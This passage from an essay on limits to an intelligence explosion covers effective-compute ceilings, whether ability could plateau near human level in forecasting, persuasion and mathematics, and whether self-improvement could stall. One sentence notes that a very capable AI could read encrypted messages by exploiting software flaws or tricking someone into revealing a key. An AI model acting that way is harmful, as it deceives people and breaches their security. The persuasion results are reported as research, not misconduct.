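Here T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. An arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers takes two numbers and produces one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Davidson and colleagues round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, which is about 3 million times the current figure, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, though they report it as 6.

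Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. In principle, a reversible computer could avoid most erasures and use less energy per operation than the limit, though nobody has built one that could compete with ordinary chips. It is also unclear how close to the limit any practical chip could get.

The estimate for the number of chips starts from electricity. In early 2025, data centres used 1 to 1.5% of the world's supply, and 10 to 20% of data centres ran AI, so AI's share was 0.1 to 0.3%. Davidson and colleagues suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000 times. Together that is a factor of 300,000, which they count as 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would add another factor of a billion, or 9 orders of magnitude.

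These assumptions are extreme. The world uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and 3,000 times that would be about a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. People would surely object to such a project long before it was finished.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares how long each kind of improvement takes:

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Main delay |
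|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 13 | about 3 months to train a new model |
| Better chips | about 6, including 2 with current technology | many months to adapt factories and produce the chips |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 | years to build new factories |
| More chips, with all of the sun's energy | about 9 more | none given |

The total is 24 orders of magnitude on Earth and 33 with all of the sun's energy. The software figure matters most for what could happen within a few years, since a company could make those gains on chips it already owned. It is also the least certain, because it depends on guesses about algorithms that nobody has invented rather than on a law of physics like Landauer's limit. Forethought gives it as 13 orders of magnitude in the summary of its essay and 12 in the main text, 7 of them from software better than the brain.

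### From effective compute to ability

Thirteen orders of magnitude of effective compute could mean a vast gain in intelligence or a modest one. Felten also warns against assuming it would be vast. He observes that computing power grew about ten-billion-fold under Moore's law, which was a big deal but did not fundamentally change human existence. He explains that people have to turn computing power into things they value, such as better health, and that each doubling brings less of them. However, those computers were tools for human researchers, whereas AI would take over the research in an intelligence explosion.

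Forethought converts effective compute into "GPT-sized" jumps, each as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Its figures imply about three orders of magnitude of effective compute per jump. Software could provide about four jumps, better chips two more, and a larger number of chips between two and five. Forethought notes that the conversion assumes additional effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has recently. We also can't infer from the number of jumps what the AI could do after each one. Someone who had used GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have known that GPT-4 was likely to be a big improvement, but could hardly have listed its abilities.

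In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) attempts a more concrete conversion by estimating what AI that has already taken over AI research would gain from better software. A company could use the improvement to run more copies of the AI or to make each copy faster or smarter. Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute could provide three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able, where a standard deviation measures how widely people in a profession differ in ability. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median.

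He expects roughly a millionfold gain in the first year after full automation:

| | At full automation | After a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent number of human-speed workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Ability of each copy | about that of the tenth-best human AI researcher | about 6 standard deviations above the best human |

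An advantage of 6 standard deviations is slightly more than the gap between the profession's median member and its best. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends at 7 to 9 standard deviations above the median, and these systems would be at about 11. He thinks they would have a 50% chance of achieving, within a year, technological progress as transformative as an extreme form of atomically precise manufacturing. On this estimate, a ceiling 6 orders of magnitude up, the lowest in Davidson and Houlden's range, would be enough to transform society.

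The figure for ability has the weakest support. Greenblatt bases it partly on exams that people also take. GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT (for college applicants) and 1.2 higher on the LSAT (for law school applicants). Successive OpenAI reasoning models each improved by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and mathematics, and at least one of those steps took ten times the computing power. Other evidence suggests a larger gain. He gets 2 to 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase from the relation between brain size and IQ, and 2 to 4 from the Go program AlphaGo Zero.

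Most of this evidence comes from within the range of human ability, and Greenblatt warns that gains could shrink sharply just beyond it. At some tasks, people may already be close to the best possible performance. He also considered measuring ability by rank, so that moving from 1,000th to 100th in a profession would count the same as moving from 10th to 1st. The scale could extend past the best human by imagining the best person from ten Earths, then from a hundred. But it seems to rise too slowly to fit Go, where he thinks the best AI we could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

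Even the same conversion can be described differently. Davidson and Houlden, drawing on Greenblatt's estimate, say the gap between the AI and a top expert would be about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one. Using Greenblatt's figures, it is 1.2 times as large if the median expert comes from a profession of two million people, and twice as large if the median expert comes from an AI company's staff, whose best researchers he puts about 3 standard deviations above the median.

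The lowest of Greenblatt's exam results suggests a gain of about half a standard deviation per tenfold increase, or three standard deviations after a millionfold increase. His systems start slightly below the best human, so they would finish about two standard deviations above. This falls short of Chalmers's AI++, which requires a gap like the one between a person and a mouse. But there could be 20 million of these systems, each thinking 200 times as fast as a person, because their number and speed don't depend on how ability scales. A critic who expects small gains in ability would also have to explain why so many fast workers, each a little better than the best human, would leave society much as it is.

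### How much evidence there is for the limits

One reader criticized Davidson and Houlden for offering no evidence about the limits, not even an informal argument. The reader said the known laws of physics barely constrain how much a better learning algorithm could help, and asked why the gain should be 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million. The reader argued that a formal model with a simulation would lead people to overestimate how much anyone knows about the size of an explosion.

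Davidson conceded part of this. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess how large various gains over the brain might be, then had others review the guesses. The figure for the learning algorithm was meant to cover every improvement nobody had thought of, and he agreed that it was especially ungrounded. He has since added to the paper that the estimate of the limits involves "a fair amount of guesswork". But he maintained that there was some evidence. He argued that one can estimate the gap between AI and human learning, and that readers can follow the reasoning behind some of the gains, such as the one from more data. He also noted that the experts could have failed to find any way to improve on the brain, but they found several that could be large.

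The reader is right that the paper gives no good reason for the top of its range. This makes it harder to know how large an explosion could get, but it is little reason to expect AI to level off near human level, since all of the reader's alternative figures were higher than Davidson and Houlden's. A critic defending a low ceiling would have to argue both that the gains over the brain are close to nothing and that closing the gap with human learning wouldn't take AI much past the best humans.

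The second claim is harder to assess. Suppose that an AI trained with 10^28 operations matches a top expert, and that better software then lets AI learn as efficiently as a human brain. The next system, trained with the same number of operations, would get the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of learning. We can't tell from estimates of effective compute whether that system would be far more intelligent than any person, or would be an expert in every field without thinking much more deeply than the best people in each.

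Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raise a different objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They argue that software progress depends on experiments as well as on researchers' effort, so if AI supplies more and more researchers but the number of chips stays the same, the shortage of chips for experiments will hold back progress. How soon this happens depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. A value below 1 means that extra labour can only partly make up for a shortage of equipment. Erdil and Barnett found no good estimate for AI research, so they used one of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they say, an explosion driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

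Erdil and Barnett admit that the evidence is poor and that AI research may be unusual, and a factory is certainly a doubtful guide to it. But their objection could be correct even if software could improve by 13 orders of magnitude, because it concerns how far AI researchers would get with a fixed supply of chips. By Greenblatt's conversion, a tenfold improvement would turn 20,000 copies into 60,000, make each 25% faster and raise each one's ability from slightly below the best human's to slightly above it. Further progress would then have to wait for more chips. Erdil and Barnett still expect AI to eventually outperform people at nearly all economically valuable work, and to speed up economic growth significantly when it does.

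## Whether thinking itself could run out of gains near human level

A shortage of chips could hold AI back even if much better minds were possible. A limit on how good thinking can get would be harder to overcome, because neither more chips nor better software would help. If that limit were just above the level of the best humans, an intelligence explosion could make AI only slightly better at thinking than they are.

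### Why a ceiling at human level would be a coincidence

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second or less, about two million times slower than light in an optical fibre. Our species is only about 300,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to refine our kind of intelligence. These facts support an argument against a near-human ceiling:

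1. How good the best human minds are depends on diet, anatomy and evolutionary history.
2. Where a ceiling on thinking lies depends on the problems themselves and on the laws of physics.
3. Nothing ties the one to the other.

Therefore a ceiling just above the best humans would be a coincidence, and we shouldn't expect one unless somebody can explain it.

AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes a version of this argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They compare belief in a human-level ceiling to seeing that the fastest person can run 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing in the universe can go faster. They add that people keep mistaking the best performance so far for the best possible. In political forecasting, for example, someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at professional pundits. In 2010 it would have been individual superforecasters,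 the people who consistently do best in forecasting tournaments, and in 2020 it would have been teams of them.

The differences between people are also large. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as reliable as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. If the human range is that wide, human level is not a natural place for gains in thinking to stop.

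Premise 3 is the weak point. AI learns largely from text that people wrote, which might tie its level to ours. The two levels can sometimes match without such a tie. An adult and a supercomputer play noughts and crosses equally well, which is no coincidence, because the game is so simple that both play it perfectly. A critic can therefore argue that people have already reached the limit in the fields that matter, or that something about human minds puts them at that limit.

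### Events that nobody can predict

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, take the first of these routes. They accept that AI far surpasses people at chess, but they think few real-world tasks resemble chess. Their argument is roughly this:

1. In some fields, chance in the events themselves causes errors that no thinker can avoid. They call this "irreducible error".
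2. Trained people already avoid nearly all the other errors in those fields.

Therefore AI cannot do much better than trained people there.

They name two such fields. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

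Forecasters usually measure error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Someone who forecasts 70% will score 0.21 on average, and someone who forecasts 60% will score 0.22. Knowing the exact probability would improve the second forecaster's average score by only 0.01.

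But the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose someone with better information can sort a large number of these events into two groups, so that two-thirds have a 95% chance of happening and one-third have a 20% chance. The average score then falls from 0.21 to 0.085, which means much of the error that looked irreducible came from missing information. Some chance would remain however much anyone knew, so premise 1 still holds. Premise 2 is much harder to defend, because nobody can tell from a forecaster's errors how much of the error a better thinker could have avoided.

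Daniel Reeves and his colleagues found in 2010 that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football games and 6% on films' box-office takings. This is some indirect evidence that thinking could run out of gains near human level, because if the crowd's knowledge adds so little, there may be little left to know.

Scott Alexander replies to this in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* on Astral Codex Ten. He points out that the markets' gain on football was half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. Leagues also work hard to keep games unpredictable, for example by capping salaries so that teams are evenly matched. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are about politics and world events, professional forecasters beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.13 on the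 Brier score, compared with 0.04 for the football markets.

He then estimates how far AI could go on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional forecasters about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100.

| Assumed lead of the best possible AI over top humans | AI's score | AI's average forecast when the market says 50% and the event then happens |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% |
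| As large as the best human team's lead over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| As large as chess programs' lead over the best players | 85 | 62% |

Alexander describes some of the arithmetic behind the scale as napkin maths, and he gives only about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans. Even the most generous row of his table shows a modest improvement. It could be possible to forecast better than the best people, but not much better.

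### AI against human forecasters

AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, a simple bot that combined Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a news search came 37th, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026). A similar bot built on an Anthropic model came 33rd in spring 2026. Start-ups have done better by adding their own research tools to such models, and one start-up, Preseen, came third that spring. On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

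The argument about ceilings depends on the margin of victory, which a ranking doesn't show. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who has worked with Preseen, calls cup placings "exhibition results" rather than stringent head-to-head contests.

ForecastBench, a set of questions that the Forecasting Research Institute keeps updating, provides a more controlled comparison. In July 2026 the institute announced that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that the test's "market questions" included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can largely answer that from climate data, unlike a question about a new war. *The Copier Line* analyzed 423,396 forecasts on market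 questions and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and none did reliably better. An entry could therefore get close to the top by repeating the price.

Both sides would also expect to see parity in a single year. AI should catch up with people in either case, then stop if people are near the limit or keep improving if they aren't. So the next few years of results will be more informative than the first win.

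Some signs suggest that AI forecasters have not reached their limit. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that they can't open some web pages that people can read, sometimes misapply probability, and miss connections other forecasters would make. A system that matches skilled people despite these faults should surpass those people once developers fix the faults. AI is also weaker at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told him they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

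The betting results are harder to interpret. FutureSearch, another start-up, gained 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. If these gains came from skill, the market prices contained errors that a better forecaster could avoid. But when thousands of people bet, a few will make large gains by luck, and we hear only about those few.

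### AI against debaters and canvassers

The size of AI's lead in persuasion is known. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

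| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect of the humans, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | the issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. In an analysis that compared each group with the AI in its own experiment, coaching cut the AI's lead from 6.0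 points to 4.1. The most persuasive individual, a coached debater, scored an estimated 9.9 points, still 4 points below the AI.

The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished (0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

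If human level means one mind working at human speed, the restricted AI was at human level and the unrestricted one was above it because of its speed. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, but it mattered a great deal in text conversation. The tie doesn't show that people write the most persuasive 50-word messages possible, since two equally good persuaders can both be far from the limit.

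In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for that charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

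None of this tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as they worded it. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and they had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up £20 to charity, on the grounds that people often donate voluntarily. *AI is Not Normal Technology* is too hasty in listing their forecasting and persuasion predictions among those "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". But the results count against the reasoning behind the persuasion prediction. If trained persuaders were near the limit, the AI's effect should not have been 50% larger than that of world-champion debaters.

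In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say the core of their thesis is a causal account of how AI affects society rather than a forecast of specific impacts. A failed prediction about persuasion would therefore not refute most of the thesis, but it would weaken their case for a near-human ceiling.

### Problems that outgrow any thinker

Computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem takes as it gets larger, suggests a different explanation:

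1. For many important problems, the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem.
2. A mind with vastly more computing power can therefore handle only slightly larger problems.
3. Being able to handle slightly larger problems makes little practical difference.

Therefore AI with vastly more computing power than a brain would achieve little more than people do.

If a problem becomes twice as hard with each added element, a thousand times as much computing power lets you handle only ten more elements. Even a gain of 13 orders of magnitude, Forethought's estimate for software, would add only 43. It would then be no coincidence for gains to run out near human level, because minds of very different power would all perform about equally well on such problems.

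A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes. With 60, there are about 7 × 10^79, so no computer could ever check them all.

But you don't have to check every route. In 1962, researchers published a method that needs only about 400 million steps for 20 cities. That saving, a factor of roughly 150 million, came from an idea rather than a faster machine. The method still takes exponential time, but others have since exploited the structure of particular problems to find provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. Quick approximate methods can usually find a route within a few per cent of the shortest. Premise 1 is about the hardest cases and exact answers, and practical problems often involve neither.

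Chess is another counterexample. Mathematicians have proved that the time needed to play perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board in the worst case. Programs still beat every human on the ordinary board, because winning only requires playing better than the opponent.

The argument also wrongly implies that people are only slightly better than mice at solving problems. A person has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse, and by this argument a thousandfold increase in computing power is worth only ten extra elements. Complexity is a reason to expect diminishing returns on some problems, but not a reason to expect them to begin at the human level.

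It does rule out some feats. Guessing a 128-bit encryption key by trial and error takes up to 2^128 attempts, and the search would remain impractical even after 43 doublings of efficiency. To read a message encrypted with such a key, a very capable AI would have to find a mistake in the software or trick someone into revealing the key.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that people can already understand anything that any mind could. He explained why in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch*:

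1. The brain is a universal computer. Given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. People can add speed and memory with tools, including whatever hardware an AI uses.
3. Understanding something is a matter of running the right program, so no mind has some further ingredient that people lack.

Therefore AI could not grasp anything that people are inherently unable to grasp.

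The LessWrong post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces a book passage in which Deutsch rejects the idea that parts of reality might be beyond human understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. He quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

His argument explains the coincidence better than the other two do. Universality is a threshold, and a computer that has crossed it cannot become more universal. If humans are the first animals to have crossed it, that would explain why the limit would lie at our level.

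Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults can't total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that they lack the knowledge and the interest, not the hardware, just as someone may never learn Mandarin because they don't want to enough. Patel thought it more likely that some people's brains are less powerful. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that Deutsch confuses what a mind could do in theory with what it does in practice. A pocket computer and a supercomputer are equally universal in principle, but nobody would use the pocket computer to forecast the weather.

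A reader of the LessWrong post disputes premise 3, arguing that Einstein's pencil made him cleverer because he could read what he had written and reason further with it. Someone who simulated an enormous mind by hand would be running the right program but would not understand the thoughts it produced. The extra hardware would help only if it became part of the person's own thinking, and nobody knows how to do that yet.

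Deutsch's conclusion is about what people could eventually understand, and he concedes that an AI could differ from people in speed and memory. So even if all his premises are true, an AI could be far above human level. An AI that thought 200 times as fast as a person would do two centuries of work in a year. A reader might be able to follow every step and still need a lifetime to get through the AI's first few months of work.

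Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with AI's help. But they acknowledge that in chess, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program. A person who only passes on the program's moves adds nothing to the team's intelligence.

### Open problems in mathematics

Whether a theorem is true does not depend on chance, so irreducible error could not hide an AI's superiority in mathematics. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so mathematics is a fair test of the complexity argument. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) reports that by July 2026, AI had already made significant contributions to research mathematics on its own.

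Individual successes don't show how often AI fails, so Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI models on a fixed set of problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website of problems that Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from 652 problems still open in August 2026, choosing those that seemed hardest and most interesting. A human solution to any of them would have been worth a paper in a high-level journal. The AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

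Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a set of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month, produced by a model it had not released. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results from an internal version of Astra on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade.

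OpenAI has warned that the October results without Lean proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom reviewed each statement that software had translated into Lean. Lean also can't measure a result's importance, which mathematicians will need time to judge.

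The solved problems had proofs that nobody had found, so human mathematicians had not reached a ceiling. It is less clear how far AI exceeds the best mathematicians. A gifted specialist who spent a year on one of these problems might have solved it, and an AI that can try hundreds of problems at once will find the neglected ones. As in the persuasion experiments, the advantage could come more from quantity than from depth. At the end of October, 51 of the 68 conjectures were still open.

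### How much room each domain leaves

| Domain | Room shown above the best humans | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Solved games | Almost none | Top players are already close to perfect play. |
| Chess | A handicap of at least 2.4 pawns | Perfect play, at an unknown distance |
| Mathematics | Enough to solve problems that specialists had left open | Unknown |
| Persuasion by text | About 4 to 6 points out of 100 over experts, most of which fades | People's attention and existing opinions |
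| Political forecasting | None clearly shown; perhaps 4 to 12 percentage points on an even question | Chance and missing information |
| Chaotic systems | Some, but it buys little extra time | The precision of measurements |

Draughts is the best example of a ceiling near human level. In 2007, researchers proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The champion Marion Tinsley had lost fewer than ten games in a career of some 45 years, so a perfect player could hardly have done better against most opponents. Chess also has a ceiling, but people had not come close to it. Alexander reports that in 1997 the best human could still beat a program that started one pawn down, and that programs can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns.

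In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. In real weather, the smallest disturbances grow faster than that, so the gain would be smaller. More intelligence would help build instruments and models but could not make up for missing measurements. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts that there is some barrier to forecasting. He adds that six-day forecasts have improved greatly since 1990, and that nobody knows whether the barrier is near today's best forecasts or far beyond them.

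AI could have very large effects even if some of these domains have low ceilings, because Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI allows for a system that excels in only a few fields. The effects depend on which fields those are. Programs have been far better than people at chess for decades without changing society much. A high ceiling in AI research would matter more, because an intelligence explosion needs that ability. So would a high ceiling in chemistry or engineering, where better designs turn into products.

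Those fields look more like mathematics than like political forecasting. An engineer can test whether a design works, and most failures have causes that a better engineer could have found. AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose a good example in forecasting, because people are more likely to be near the limit there than in, say, energy generation. Reeves doubts that AI forecasters will pull far ahead, but he complains in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that Alexander would give the normal-technology view too much credit even if it were right about irreducible error in forecasting.

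However, the domains overlap. A new drug has to work in human bodies, which nobody can simulate well, and a new power station needs permission from politicians whom nobody can reliably predict. If prediction could not improve much, such projects would be slower and riskier, but that would not stop an AI from designing a better drug or a cheaper power station than any person could.

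## Whether self-improvement could stall before it reaches the ceiling

AI might not reach the ceiling by improving itself. AI research needs ideas that researchers can still find, computers to test them on, and data to learn from. If any of these runs short when AI is near human level, progress could stall there, even if much better thinking is possible. How long the stall lasts would depend on how easily people or AI could get more of what was missing.

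### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide the self-improvement loop into three links:

1. How much more efficient software becomes when research effort rises. This is r, the returns to research.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. Effort here combines the work of people, the work of AI and the computing power used for experiments.
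3. How much more capable AI becomes when software becomes more efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues express each link as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop. If the strength is above 1, AI progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of human researchers and chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, progress slows once those inputs stop growing. Handing all the research to AI does not guarantee a strength above 1, so they disagree with Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

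A feedback loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up progress a lot. Suppose the strength is 0.6, and growth in staff and chips would improve AI by one unit a year without any feedback. That unit speeds up research enough to add another 0.6, which adds 0.36, and so on. The total is 2.5, so progress would eventually be 2.5 times as fast as without the loop, for as long as companies kept adding staff and chips. At a strength of 0.2 it would be only 1.25 times as fast, and at 0.9 ten times. Evidence that the loop's strength is below 1 therefore shows that AI can't keep accelerating by itself, but not that it will stall.

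### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known reason to expect a stall is that each improvement may make the next one harder to find. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. If improvements do get harder to find, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, may be below 1, and even fully automated research would slow down.

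But self-improvement might slow down very gradually. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, AI does all the research from the start, and software initially doubles about every eleven days. The table uses their rule for how the doubling time changes, but holds r constant and ignores the ceiling.

| r | Time for a thousandfold improvement | Time for a millionfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.2 months | 5.5 months |
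| 1 | 3.8 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 13 months |
| 0.4 | 22 months | 44 years |

With r at 0.8, each doubling takes about 5% longer than the one before, and software still becomes a million times as efficient in just over a year. Progress comes close to stalling only if r is much lower. All four rows depend on the eightfold speed-up that Davidson and Houlden expect from full automation, so they don't apply if AI can do only part of the research.

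To estimate r from past data, economists divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both are uncertain. Among the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect, staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort has tripled each year, the published estimates of software progress imply very different values of r:

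| Growth in software efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 |

Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1, and Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 is close to the fourth row. Someone who counts only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, could conclude from the same period that r is below 1. No one outside the companies knows how much computing power they use to run AI models as researchers, which is a growing part of the effort.

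Ideas could also run out in one part of the work before the others. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of model training than with others, which would cause what they call growth spurts. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed to 55% of the original amount, and making it a thousand times as efficient reduces it to just over 50%. Overall efficiency can at most double, so the spurt ends unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Some processes also have low ceilings. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

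### Experiments that need computing power

Researchers have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, while the other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but computing power stayed the same, most of the new researchers would be waiting for computing power to test their ideas.

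Suppose Erdil and Barnett's elasticity of substitution of 0.7 is right for AI research, and labour and experiments matter equally at the start. Ten times as much labour would then make research 2.4 times as productive, and a hundred times as much would make it 3.7 times as productive. No amount of labour could make research more than about five times as productive.

This kind of limit caps the speed of research, not the level AI can reach. Research at five times the old pace could still take AI well past human level within a few years, though the pace would fall as ideas became harder to find.

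We don't know whether 0.7 is close to the true value. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but the results were inconclusive. The answer depends largely on how big experiments must be to be informative. If tests on small models are a good guide to large ones, better software reduces the computing power each test needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If only tests near full size are informative, the chips can run fewer tests as models grow. The table above gives some evidence for the second possibility, since software efficiency has improved faster at frontier scale than at small scale. Some improvements seem to help mainly in large models, and a company that could not afford larger models would not benefit much from them.

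More chips would ease the shortage of experiments. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022. So the shortage is more likely to delay self-improvement than to end it, unless the stock of computing power stops growing.

### Human data and answers that nobody can check

A model that learns by predicting human text learns from examples of human ability. This could explain a stall near human level in particular, because the model has no better examples to learn from. To go further, it needs another way to tell which answers are better.

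In mathematics, games and much of programming, a computer can check an AI's answers. In a guest post on Noahpinion in September 2026, the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam expects AI to become superhuman in such fields, and thinks it already has in games and parts of mathematics. He doesn't expect these abilities to carry over automatically to judgement in other fields. When no program can check an answer, developers can ask people to rate it, but people can't reliably reward an idea they don't understand.

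Sometimes real-world feedback is available, but slow. A program can pass or fail a test within a minute, while a business plan may take a year to succeed or fail. In that year, a model could get half a million one-minute test results on its programs. Running many slow projects at once would produce more results, though each project would cost money and take just as long.

Some improvements in AI research are easier to check than others. An engineer can quickly check whether a change makes a model cheaper to run, but finding out whether a new neural network design is worth adopting may take months. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up the easily checked work more.

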